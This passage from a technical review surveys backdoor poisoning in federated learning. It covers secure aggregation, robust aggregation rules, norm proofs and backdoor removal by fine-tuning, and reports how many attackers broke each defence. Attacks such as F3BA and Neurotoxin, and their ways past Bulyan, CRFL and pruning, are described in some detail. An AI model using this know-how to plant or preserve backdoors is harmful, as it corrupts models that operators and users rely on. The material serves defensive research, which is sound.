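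There is more direct evidence for another kind of client-side repair. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, studied why an attack's effect lasts after the attackers have left. Let $\delta_t$ be the shift in the global weights that remains from a past attack. If each honest client takes one training step and the server averages the results, then approximately

$$\delta_t=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(I-\eta_c H_i)\,\delta_{t-1},$$

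where $H_i$ is the Hessian of client $i$'s loss, $I$ the identity matrix and $\eta_c$ the client's learning rate. If $H_i\delta_{t-1}$ is zero for every client, the honest gradients do not respond to the shift, and it stays in the model unchanged. In FL-WBC, honest clients therefore add random noise during local training to the weights whose gradients barely change from step to step.

Sun, Li and colleagues report that adding FL-WBC to robust aggregation removed the attack's effect even when five of the ten devices in an attack round were malicious, a setting in which the median and the trimmed mean alone failed. Across their experiments, removal took one round when clients had similar data and up to five when they did not, with almost no loss of accuracy. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen set of images without using a trigger, and the derivation of FL-WBC assumes FedAvg. *FedDefender*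 (2023) also pairs hardened local training with robust rules, but against attacks that lower overall accuracy. The success of FL-WBC does not show whether FLIP would work with robust aggregation, because FL-WBC's noise does not need to point in any particular direction. A correction against a specific trigger does need to, and if a robust rule discards the few updates containing that correction, nothing is left to repair the model with.

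## Which defences work when the server sees only the sum of updates

A server can run the median or Krum only if it sees each client's update, and some systems are designed to prevent that. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL* that a server can reconstruct sensitive training data from the gradients a client sends. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but it also hides malicious updates.

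### How the masks cancel

Bonawitz and colleagues published the first practical protocol in 2017, and *DisAgg* (2026) gives a short account of it. Each client $i$ converts its update into whole numbers $x_i$, and all sums wrap around at a fixed modulus $R$. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask $m_{ij}$, which one adds and the other subtracts:

$$y_i=x_i+\sum_{j>i}m_{ij}-\sum_{j<i}m_{ji}\pmod R,\qquad \sum_i y_i=\sum_i x_i\pmod R.$$

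Suppose $R=100$ and three clients have the updates 4, 7 and 2. The first and second share the mask 58, the first and third share 23, and the second and third share 91.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +58 +23 | 85 |
| 2 | 7 | −58 +91 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | −23 −91 | 88 |

The messages add up to 213, which wraps around to 13, the sum of the updates. Each message on its own looks like a random number.

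If client 3 loses its connection before sending anything, its masks no longer cancel. To prepare for this, the clients give each other shares of their keys at the start, and the server uses the shares to reconstruct the missing masks. A message that arrives after that would have no protection, so each client also adds a second, private mask, which the server can remove only for clients that stayed connected.

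The same protocol can support a data-weighted average. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), each client encodes an aggregation factor with its update before masking both.

### What a sum can support

FedAvg needs only the sum, so it works unchanged. The median cannot be computed from the sum alone, because sets of updates with the same sum can have different medians. The five updates from the earlier example, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 6.0, add up to 10.3 and have a median of 1.1. Five updates of 2.06 also add up to 10.3, but their median is 2.06. The same argument rules out the trimmed mean, Krum and FLAME's clustering.

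Robust learning rate is an exception because its vote is a sum of plus and minus signs, which clients could send as a second masked vector. A malicious client could then hide a thousand votes in one message, so the server would need proof that every entry is a valid vote. *OPA* (2024) describes such a proof for bRSA, a rule in which clients send only zeros and ones. Even with that proof, a client could vote one way and send an update that points the other way, unless it also had to prove that the two match.

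Defences that work on the global model, such as CRFL, fine-tuning after training and BaFFLe's vote, are much easier to keep because they never use an individual update. FLIP also works, since the server only has to compute an ordinary average.

Federated pruning also works when the server sees only the sum, because the server only needs to average the clients' neuron rankings. But if clients mask their rankings, a malicious client can rank a neuron at position one million, so masked rankings would need a range check.

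Undoing an attacker's contribution is the hardest case. FedRecover replays training from stored individual updates, which a server that sees only sums does not have. Such a server will also struggle to identify the attacker. Plain subtraction might still work if every remaining client kept a running total of its own updates. The server could collect the masked sum of those totals and attribute the rest of the model's change to the removed client. In the five-update example, that is 10.3 − 4.3 = 6.0. This requires every remaining client to be reachable and honest, which is unrealistic for millions of phones but may be realistic for ten hospitals. It also reveals the removed client's total to the server.

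### Comparing the sums of random groups

*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) splits the clients into random groups, so the server sees each group's sum instead of only the total. Suppose nine clients form three groups of three, each honest client sends 1, and one attacker sends 6. The group sums are 3, 3 and 8, so the server can discard the third group without identifying the attacker, but it also loses that group's two honest updates.

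Three attackers could defeat this by placing one in each group, since every group's sum would then be 1 + 1 + 6 = 8. SAFELearning therefore keeps the groups secret from the clients and draws new ones every round. Random grouping rarely spreads attackers evenly in a large system. With 27 attackers in 27 groups of 37 clients each, the probability of exactly one attacker in each group is below one in ten billion.

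The server sees only the highest bits of each group's sum. It measures each group's distance from the current global model and calculates the standard deviation of these distances. If the standard deviation exceeds a threshold based on recent rounds, the server replaces the farthest group's contribution with the current global model and tests again.

Zhang, Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients with non-IID CIFAR-10 data in 27 groups. When the attack came near the end of training, the server detected it every time in most settings, with no false alarms, and the backdoor failed. When attackers outnumbered the groups, training stalled because the server kept replacing most of the groups. When many attackers were present from the first round, they planted the backdoor, but the model failed to learn its main task.

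These results depend on the assumption that attackers must scale up their updates. BackFed's repeated attack planted a backdoor under FedAvg with updates of ordinary size. One such update among 37 would barely change a group's sum and might not change its highest bits at all.

The protocol requires little computation and communication. With 100,000 numbers per update and 15% of clients dropping out, each client needed about 0.2 seconds of computation and 1.33 megabytes of communication, and the server needed 191 seconds. However, the protocol gives up some privacy. Zhang, Li and colleagues choose the number of visible bits so that a mathematical bound on what the server can infer about one client is the same as for the full sum, but the actual leaks may still differ.

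### Proving that an update is short

Norm clipping limits the length of each update. A server that sees only the sum cannot measure individual lengths, so clients have to clip their own updates, and dishonest clients may not do so. RoFL enforces the limit by requiring a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each client sends a commitment, which hides its update and prevents the client from changing it later, and proves that the committed update is within the limit. The server rejects any client whose proof fails.

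Proving that an update's length is within a limit takes two steps because the arithmetic wraps around. With a modulus of 100, a weight change of 10 has a square of 100, which wraps to 0 and would pass any limit. So the client first proves that each weight change is small, then that the sum of their squares is within the limit.

The server also has to choose the length limit without seeing the updates. In Lycklama and colleagues' method, clients report the lengths of their updates, and the server sets the limit to 1.5 times the median. False reports from a minority of clients cannot push the median outside the range of honest reports, and the lengths reveal little about anyone's data.

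In tests, a limit on the norm of each update stopped an attacker who controlled one client in a single round. An attacker who controlled one client in every round also failed to change the model's answers on common kinds of image. On rare kinds, the attack passed 50% success after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 on CIFAR-10. The attack also worked on common images with an added pixel pattern, which made them behave like rare ones. Backdoors with an added trigger are therefore hard for norm limits to stop. This fits BackFed's results, where norm clipping stopped the single scaled attack but not the repeated one.

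Lycklama and colleagues reply that an attacker must control more than 1% of all clients to be picked this regularly, which can mean hundreds of thousands of phones. This is a good argument when the clients are phones, but it doesn't apply to a group of 20 banks that all take part in every round.

The table shows the overhead with 48 clients when RoFL limits each weight change separately and checks a random sample of the changes. The sampling assumes that a successful attack must exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of the weights.

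| Weights in the model | Secure aggregation alone (seconds per round) | With proofs (seconds per round) | Increase in bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 2 | 20 | 24× |
| 62,000 | 2 | 38 | 25× |
| 273,000 | 21 | 131 | 24× |
| 818,000 | 881 | 1,114 | 25× |

The proofs add relatively little to the largest model's training time because it is already so long. Checking only a sample of the weights does not work for a limit on an update's total length, since one unchecked weight could make the sum of squares wrap around. For the model with 273,000 weights, the version with this limit took over 100 times as long as secure aggregation alone. Compressing the updates reduced this to 10 times but lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%.

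A malicious client can also disrupt RoFL by using inconsistent masks, which forces the server to abandon the round. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that completes the round anyway. Clients send encrypted updates and split their keys into shares for a committee of other clients. The committee excludes anyone whose shares are invalid and helps the server recover only the sum of the remaining keys, which unlocks only the sum of the updates. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds per aggregation, including proofs of length. ACORN-robust, the closest earlier protocol, took at least 203 to 341 seconds, mostly spent waiting for replies over 9 to 13 rounds of messages, compared with three rounds for Armadillo.

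Those figures are for updates of about 1,000 to 16,000 numbers, and Ma and colleagues consider large language models out of scope. At the upper end, each client spent about 15 seconds on computation, nearly all of it on proofs. An update to a LoRA adapter with 16.8 million parameters is about a thousand times longer. If computation time grew in proportion to the update's length, each client would need more than four hours per round.

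### Splitting updates between servers

Krum and FLAME compare clients' updates with each other, which a norm proof cannot do. To run them on hidden updates, most designs use two or more servers that do not share the data they receive. In the private version of FLAME by Nguyen and colleagues, each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. An update of 1.3 might become 58.2 and −56.9. Adding updates is easy because each server adds the parts it holds. Computing angles and clusters requires multiplying and comparing values across the two sets of parts, so the servers must exchange encrypted messages throughout.

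Nguyen and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with DBSCAN, a simpler clustering algorithm, to save time in the encrypted version of FLAME. On CIFAR-10, the encrypted version removed every poisoned model, while the ordinary version missed a few. But the encrypted version was up to about a thousand times slower. With 100 clients and a word-prediction model of about 20 million parameters, the servers needed 22,082 seconds, or about six hours, for one round. At that speed, 300 rounds would take eleven weeks. Encryption also doesn't improve the rule itself, so FLAME's failure against BackFed's repeated attack would presumably carry over.

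Recent designs do part of the computation outside encryption. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies every update by the same secret random number, so the servers can decrypt and sort masked values. If that number is 10, the five Krum scores from the earlier example, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.13 and 46.1, become 2, 5, 5, 13 and 4,610. Their order stays the same, so Krum picks the same client. The common factor also preserves ratios, so the servers learn more than they would from a sum. The system supports Krum, the trimmed mean, FLTrust and norm clipping, and it keeps updates private unless all the servers collude. Kasyap and colleagues report that it runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems with several servers.

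Shortening the update vectors also saves time. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) does this with a random projection that approximately preserves the distances between updates. Two servers then run the defence on the short, encrypted versions. This cut computation by a factor of 25 to 35 and communication by a factor of 17, compared with the same system without compression. It suits distance-based rules such as Krum, but not the median, which needs the original coordinates.

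*SLVR* (2025) uses encrypted computation to test each hidden update on other clients' validation data. This check can single out one client's update, whereas BaFFLe's validators can only accept or reject a whole round.

All of these systems depend on the servers staying independent. Ma and colleagues argue that one organisation can rarely guarantee this for servers it runs itself, and that outside servers add engineering work and risk. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up such arrangements even with an external non-profit organisation. A server might also apply the rule incorrectly. According to *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), most protocols that let clients check the server's work cover only rules that are largely linear, but PRoVeFL lets clients check robust rules as long as at least one server is honest.

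### Inputs each defence requires

| Defence | What the server needs | If it sees only sums |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Sum of updates, and of dataset sizes if weighted | Works |
| Norm clipping | Length of each update | Needs norm proofs |
| Robust learning rate | Sum of updates and sum of signs | Needs a second sum and proofs of valid votes |
| Median, trimmed mean, FoundationFL | Every client's value for each weight | Needs encrypted computation |
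| Krum, FLAME, RKD | Distances or angles for individual updates | Needs encrypted computation |
| CRFL | Global model | Works |
| Fine-tuning after training | Final model and suitable data | Works |
| Federated pruning | Final model and average ranking | Works, with range checks if rankings are masked |
| SCRUB-FL | Final model, average generator and clean images | Works |
| Subtraction, FedRecover, FAUN | List of attackers and stored individual updates | Does not work in its usual form |
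| Unlearning at the client | Global model and the departing client's help | Works |
| BaFFLe | Recent global models and clients' votes | Works |
| FLIP | Sum of updates from clients that harden their training | Works |
| FL-PLAS | Sum of feature extractors, weighted by data size | Works |

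## Aggregation defences and removal, compared and combined

A server that sees individual updates can replace FedAvg with a robust aggregation rule, clean the finished model, or do both. The comparisons so far give no clear ranking. In tests by Wehbi and colleagues, removal cut the attack success rate (ASR) far more than FLAME or FLTrust did. In BackFed, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the best aggregation rule depended on the attack. An operator can't predict from either result how well the two approaches would work together.

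### Three families under the same attacks

Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, sorted federated defences into three families and tested seven of them:

- Model refinement changes the global model to erase a possible backdoor. FedDF averages the clients' models as usual, then trains the result on unlabelled data to match their averaged outputs. FedRAD does the same with median outputs and gives more weight to clients whose outputs are often the median. The third method is the federated pruning described earlier.
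- Robust aggregation limits or excludes suspicious updates. The tests covered Bulyan, robust learning rate and DeepSight, which groups clients partly by how their models respond to random inputs and drops groups with too many suspicious members.
- Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee. CRFL, with its clipping, noise and vote, was the only one tested.

Fang and Chen used 20 clients with non-IID data, four of them malicious, and the server picked each round's participants at random. They ran the distributed attack, Neurotoxin and their own F3BA, which uses an optimised trigger, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table shows how much six of the defences reduced performance when nobody attacked.

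| Defence | Family | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | None | 71.7 | 37.8 |
| FedDF | Refinement | 70.0 | 37.0 |
| FedRAD | Refinement | 68.6 | 35.9 |
| Federated pruning | Refinement | 63.3 | 32.1 |
| Robust learning rate | Robust aggregation | 65.6 | 33.2 |
| DeepSight | Robust aggregation | 64.3 | 31.1 |
| Bulyan | Robust aggregation | 61.0 | 28.9 |

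The two distillation methods took little compute but gave little protection. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks succeeded against all three refinement methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, only F3BA succeeded, and the other two attacks faded as updates from honest clients outweighed them. This is weak evidence that the defences work, because the distributed attack also failed on Tiny-ImageNet against plain FedAvg in this setting. Pruning caused sudden losses of accuracy in some rounds, which Fang and Chen attribute to erasing large weights that were important to the main task.

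These refinement methods ran between training rounds, so the results show how well cleaning works when malicious clients can plant the backdoor again. A single cleaning after the last round might work better.

Among the robust rules, robust learning rate and DeepSight both failed against F3BA. Robust learning rate reversed about the same share of weights under F3BA as under plain FedAvg, so its vote detected almost nothing unusual. DeepSight's groups were unstable on non-IID data, and the method often did the same as FedAvg.

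Fang and Chen had to adapt F3BA to get past Bulyan, and the adapted attack needed more rounds than it did against the other defences. They then varied the number of attackers while keeping the server's assumed number at four, the most that Bulyan's guarantee allows with 20 clients.

| Malicious clients | ASR, CIFAR-10, round 50 (%) | ASR, CIFAR-10, round 100 (%) | ASR, Tiny-ImageNet, round 100 (%) | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10, round 100 (%) |
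|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 66.3 |
| 4 | 37.2 | 61.2 | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 80.9 | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| 8 | 99.3 | 88.9 | 100.0 | 56.8 |

Bulyan stopped two attackers but not four, although four was within its assumed limit. Test length also matters a lot. With six attackers on CIFAR-10, Bulyan would have appeared successful if the experiment had ended at round 50. Differences of a few points in clean accuracy mean little here, since Bulyan scored higher with two attackers (66.3%) than with none (61.0%).

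F3BA reached an ASR of nearly 100% against CRFL with a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.001. Fang and Chen then raised the noise until the certified radius covered the trigger, although the proof behind that radius assumes a convex loss, which these networks do not have. The extra noise stopped F3BA in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy compared with FedAvg. Fang and Chen do not say which noise level did this, but the levels they tried above 0.001 were 0.002, 0.005 and 0.01.

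Some of F3BA's success may come from its optimised trigger, since Dao and colleagues found that such triggers can fool even an unpoisoned model. But a version of the attack without the optimised trigger still reached 84.5% against CRFL on CIFAR-10 after 100 rounds, compared with 98.8% for the full attack. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, where the two versions reached 65.5% and 99.9%.

The share of malicious clients was also high, at one in five. F3BA took longer when Fang and Chen used 100 clients with four attackers and FedAvg. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 34% after 50 rounds and 75% after 100, and was still rising.

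Fang and Chen recommend Bulyan or CRFL to operators who can accept some loss of accuracy. This is reasonable as a ranking of the seven defences, but four attackers were enough to break Bulyan, and CRFL worked only with noise that few operators would accept. They tested each defence separately, so their results don't show whether a robust rule and a removal method would make up for each other's failures.

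### Why one kind of defence may leave a gap

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux et al., first posted in 2025) argues that aggregation defences and removal should be combined. The argument uses the deviation $\delta$ introduced earlier, the distance between the expected averages of the malicious and honest updates.

Aggregation defences, which they call the anvil, stop backdoors with a large deviation. Removal, the hammer, erases backdoors with a small one. Let $\delta_{\text{agg}}$ be the deviation above which the aggregation defence keeps a backdoor out, and $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ the deviation below which removal erases it. With the aggregation defence alone, the server is exposed to any backdoor that works below $\delta_{\text{agg}}$. With removal alone, it is exposed to any backdoor above $\delta_{\text{rem}}$. With both, the exposed range is

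$$\delta_{\text{rem}}\le\delta\le\delta_{\text{agg}},$$

which is empty if $\delta_{\text{agg}}<\delta_{\text{rem}}$. If the rule stops everything above 3 and removal erases everything below 5, nothing gets through. If removal only works below 2, a backdoor with a deviation of 2.5 survives both.

Adding a second aggregation defence may not help, for the same reason. If one rule stops deviations above 3 and another stops those above 4, the two together still let through everything below 3.

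The argument that an aggregation defence alone lets some malicious update through is close to a proof, but it doesn't show that such an update can plant a working backdoor.

The claim that fine-tuning undoes small changes to the weights more easily than large ones is an intuition, based on the limited distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because the analysis behind FL-WBC showed that a shift in the weights can persist if the honest gradients do not respond to it. The same could happen during fine-tuning, however small the shift is.

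The argument does not guarantee that the two thresholds overlap, so only experiments can show whether they do. The experiments vary the number of attackers and report the ASR, not the deviation, so they do not locate either threshold.

A fixed $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ may not exist, because deviation describes the updates in one round, while removal acts on a model trained over many rounds. Suppose the malicious updates differ from the honest ones by 0.1 in the same direction every round, and honest training doesn't counteract them. Under FedAvg with 20 clients, one attacker shifts the model by 0.005 per round, or 0.5 after 100 rounds. Eight attackers shift it by 4 over the same 100 rounds. The deviation is 0.1 in both cases, but removal must undo a shift eight times as large in the second.

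### Clipped super-fine-tuning

For removal, Fenaux and colleagues adapted super-fine-tuning, which Sha, He and colleagues proposed in 2022 for centrally trained models. Ordinary fine-tuning continues training on clean data. Super-fine-tuning also repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which ranged from 0.0003 to peaks of up to 0.1 in the original experiments. The large steps presumably push the model away from its backdoored weights, and the small ones let it recover accuracy.

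On federated models, the original method destroyed the accuracy and left the backdoor in place. Fenaux and colleagues fixed this by clipping the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient on a batch of clean examples, $\eta_s$ the learning rate at step $s$ and $c$ a limit, then each step is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta_s\,g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right).$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients clipped to a maximum length of 2, no step can move the weights by more than 0.2. Without clipping, a gradient of length 50 would move them by 5.

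The main experiments used 2,000 clean labelled images, 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and made 100 passes over them. Fenaux and colleagues took these images from the training set before dividing the rest among the clients, so the images closely matched the clients' data. The researchers expect a real server to collect its images independently, and those could be a worse match.

Clean accuracy and the ASR both levelled off after about 20 passes, so a server can stop once accuracy no longer improves. However, stable accuracy does not show that the backdoor has gone, because both measures also levelled off for the model trained without an aggregation defence, with the ASR usually levelling off at a high value.

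The clipping limit is harder to choose. Fenaux and colleagues set it by experiment, at 2 for most defences with 2,000 images and at 5 or 10 with 500. An operator can measure how each limit affects accuracy but not how it affects an unknown backdoor.

### How many attackers break each defence

The tests used 20 clients, of which one, two, four or eight were malicious. The attacker knew the aggregation rule and its settings, and saw every honest update before sending its own. A real attacker would usually know far less, so these tests are demanding. Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as broken if the ASR reaches 50%.

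Two of the defences appear here for the first time. Median-of-means splits the clients into random groups, averages each group and takes the coordinate-wise median of those averages. Multi-Metrics combines several distance measures to find suspicious updates. Norm bounding is another name for norm clipping. The table shows the smallest number of attackers that broke each defence.

| Defence | Alone | With clipped super-fine-tuning |
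|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No protection | 1 |
| Krum | 1 | Not broken by 8 |
| FLAME | 2 | Not broken by 8 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | Not broken by 8 |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 |

The evidence for combining an aggregation rule with backdoor removal is strongest for Krum. One attacker was enough to break either Krum or fine-tuning alone, but eight could not break the two together. Eight is also the largest number of attackers for which Krum's guarantee holds with 20 clients.

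The table also shows that a server can keep Krum's code unchanged and get good results by adding fine-tuning at the end, but a server that uses the plain average is still vulnerable to a single well-informed attacker after the same fine-tuning.

All three pairings that withstood every attacker require the server to see each client's update. A server that sees only sums of updates could use norm bounding, with clients proving that their updates are within the bound, and then fine-tune the model. However, this pairing withstood only two attackers.

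An earlier version of the paper, which did not include FLAME or Multi-Metrics in the pairings, gives more detailed results. The table below shows the ASR after fine-tuning on 2,000 images, averaged over three runs, for a backdoor triggered by a small patch.

| Defence before fine-tuning | 1 attacker (%) | 2 attackers (%) | 4 attackers (%) | 8 attackers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 87.5 | 93.7 | 91.5 | 98.7 |
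| Krum | 11.7 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 36.3 |
| Norm bounding | 17.3 | 40.3 | 67.9 | 84.0 |
| Median-of-means | 4.8 | 84.7 | 96.7 | 90.8 |

Median-of-means alone was enough against one attacker, with an ASR of 5.9% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR by about one percentage point, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. With two attackers, the ASR was 99.8% before fine-tuning and 84.7% after it.

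The type of trigger also affects how well these combinations work. When Fenaux and colleagues blended a pattern into the whole image instead of adding a patch, median-of-means with fine-tuning worked against two attackers, with an ASR of 7.1%, but failed against four. Krum with fine-tuning kept the ASR below 10% for every number of attackers tested.

### Why the pairings differ

The server runs the same fine-tuning code after every aggregation rule, so any rule can be paired with fine-tuning. The pairings differ in the kind of backdoor that the rule lets through.

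Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics can reject an update entirely, so a malicious update must resemble the honest ones as a whole to have any effect. Norm bounding and median-of-means let every client contribute something, so small malicious contributions can add up across clients or across weights.

Under norm bounding, malicious updates add up across clients. With 20 clients and a limit of $M$ on each update, one attacker can shift the average by at most $M/20$, but eight can shift it by up to $0.4M$ without any update exceeding the limit. This fits the steady rise in the ASR from 17.3% to 84.0%. With eight attackers, the backdoor succeeded at every limit tested. Lower limits delayed it but also cut clean accuracy by up to 20%.

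In median-of-means, a few attackers can move the median only slightly for any one weight, but they can do so for all of them. If $d$ weights each shift by $s$, the whole model shifts by $s\sqrt d$, which is about 3.2 for ten million weights and a shift of 0.001 each. Fenaux and colleagues say this is why changes that look negligible one weight at a time eventually plant the backdoor.

Krum does not dilute a malicious update that it selects. In a test with a single attacker on CIFAR-10, it selected the malicious update every time. So if the gap argument is right, Krum works well with fine-tuning only because the attacker has to keep the malicious update so close to the honest ones that fine-tuning can easily erase the resulting backdoor.

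Another possible explanation is that Krum uses one client's update per round and produces a less accurate model than averaging does, and fine-tuning may overwrite more of such a model, including the backdoor. Measuring how far the accepted malicious updates were from the honest ones, and how far fine-tuning then moved each model, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Tests with older attacks also raise doubts about deviation as the explanation. Fenaux and colleagues describe Neurotoxin as using small updates, and describe model replacement, which tries to overwrite the global model, as using large ones. By the gap argument, removal should work on Neurotoxin and Krum on model replacement, but the results for the patch trigger were the reverse.

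| Attack | Size of updates | ASR with Krum alone (%) | ASR with fine-tuning alone (%) | ASR with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | Small | 4.2 | 99.0 | 4.2 |
| Model replacement | Large | 100.0 | 6.3 | 14.3 |

The blended trigger gave the same pattern. Clean accuracy under Krum with model replacement was only 10%, so the attack had destroyed the model and the 100% ASR is little evidence of a backdoor. Krum had still accepted the kind of update it should be best at rejecting. Neurotoxin's small updates may have built up over many rounds into a backdoor that fine-tuning could not remove, which would again suggest that deviation in one round is the wrong measure.

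These results weaken the explanation more than the practical advice, because two defences with different weaknesses can be worth combining even if nobody can say exactly how they differ. Krum and fine-tuning failed on different attacks, and the two together had a low ASR on both. Fine-tuning alone failed against four of the seven combinations of attack and trigger in this test, while the two together succeeded against all seven.

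### What "not broken" leaves behind

Some of the backdoor survived even in the three unbroken pairings, where the ASR was still between 13.7% and 35.5%. At the upper end, more than a third of triggered inputs give the attacker's chosen output. Ordinary mistakes probably account for only a small part of this. When older attacks failed against Krum, the ASR was between 1.5% and 4.2%, which is a fair estimate of the level without a working backdoor.

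A 50% threshold hides this. An attacker who can try several times, or who needs only one success, could accept a much lower rate. If 20% counted as broken, Krum with fine-tuning would fail against eight attackers in the detailed patch-trigger results, and norm bounding with fine-tuning would fail against two. Krum would still be the best aggregation rule to combine with removal, but every pairing in that table would be broken at eight attackers.

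The same threshold affects whether fine-tuning alone is judged effective. Fenaux and colleagues tested it against eight attackers using Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive super-fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 95.5% to 35.7%, and they concluded that the attack was ineffective.

The loss in accuracy depends on the baseline. In the detailed results, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Krum's models by at most 4.05 percentage points, which Fenaux and colleagues call limited. But Krum had already lowered accuracy before fine-tuning. Across both triggers, models had a clean accuracy of 69.6% to 76.2% after Krum and fine-tuning, compared with 81.6% to 84.6% for attacked models with no defence. For the same number of attackers and the same trigger, Krum and fine-tuning together lowered accuracy by between 7 and 12 points. This larger loss is the relevant one for an operator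 deciding whether to give up plain averaging.

Norm bounding with fine-tuning lost much less clean accuracy, staying at about 84% in every test. Against one attacker with a patch trigger, its ASR was 17.3%, compared with 11.7% for Krum with fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy was eight points higher. A consortium of 20 hospitals might sensibly choose norm bounding if it fears one compromised member, but norm bounding is not enough if it fears four.

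The number of clean images also changes the ranking. With 500 images, fine-tuning brought the ASR below 50% in seven of eight tests after median-of-means and six of eight after norm bounding, compared with three and four with 2,000 images. After Krum, it did so in all eight tests with either number. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the model overfits the smaller set and overwrites more of what it had learned.

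The model also loses useful knowledge. With 500 images, clean accuracy after Krum was between 57.4% and 64.4%. After median-of-means with one attacker and a patch trigger, clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 33.0%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from damaging the model.

Fenaux and colleagues also varied the number of images from 100 to 5,000 for Krum with fine-tuning. Going from 100 to 500 images raised clean accuracy by 25.3 points, while going from 2,000 to 5,000 raised it by only 2.3. The average ASR over five runs was below 50% for every size, but one run with 100 images ended at 67.7%. Results varied widely between runs at several sizes, including 2,000, so a single cleaning could turn out better or worse than the average.

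### Non-IID data and handwritten digits

Fine-tuning after Krum also lowered the ASR on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. With Krum alone, the ASR was 96.8% to 100.0%, depending on the number of attackers, and fine-tuning brought it below 50% in every case. Clean accuracy after fine-tuning was between 72.6% and 74.3%, a change of between −2.9 and +3.5 points. Fine-tuning therefore sometimes recovered accuracy that the model had lost by learning from one unrepresentative client at a time.

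This is encouraging, because non-IID data breaks the assumptions behind Krum's guarantee. But the test used only the patch trigger and moderate differences between clients' data. The reported accuracy is also an average, which could hide lower accuracy for clients with rare data. Krum may ignore their updates, and a general clean set may contain few examples like theirs.

On handwritten digits, Fenaux and colleagues used 2,400 clean images, again 4% of the training data. Krum alone failed for every number of attackers tested, with an ASR of at least 99.8%. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR to between 8.6% and 23.9% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. It worked without gradient clipping, so the need for clipping seems to depend on the model and dataset.

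A network trained on those 2,400 images alone reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with at least 97.4% for the cleaned federated models. The clients' data therefore added only about three points of accuracy, while introducing the risk of a backdoor. Any server with enough clean data to fine-tune a model should make this comparison, since training without the clients may be accurate enough and would prevent them from inserting backdoors.

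Handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 are both sets of small images with ten classes. It is unclear whether 4% of the training data would be enough for a task with thousands of classes, or what would count as a representative clean set for a language model. Ye and colleagues tested seven aggregation rules in fine-tuning a language model, but their attack had no hidden trigger.

The attacker in these tests was also less prepared for fine-tuning than for the aggregation rule. The attacks aimed for the largest deviation the rule would accept, on the theory that this makes a backdoor hardest to remove. The Neurotoxin result suggests that something other than deviation determines whether a backdoor survives, in which case another attack on the same pair of defences might do better. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning*, report that an attacker who anticipated pruning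 or neuron clipping after FedAvg defeated both. Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning have not yet been tested against an attacker who optimises directly against both steps.
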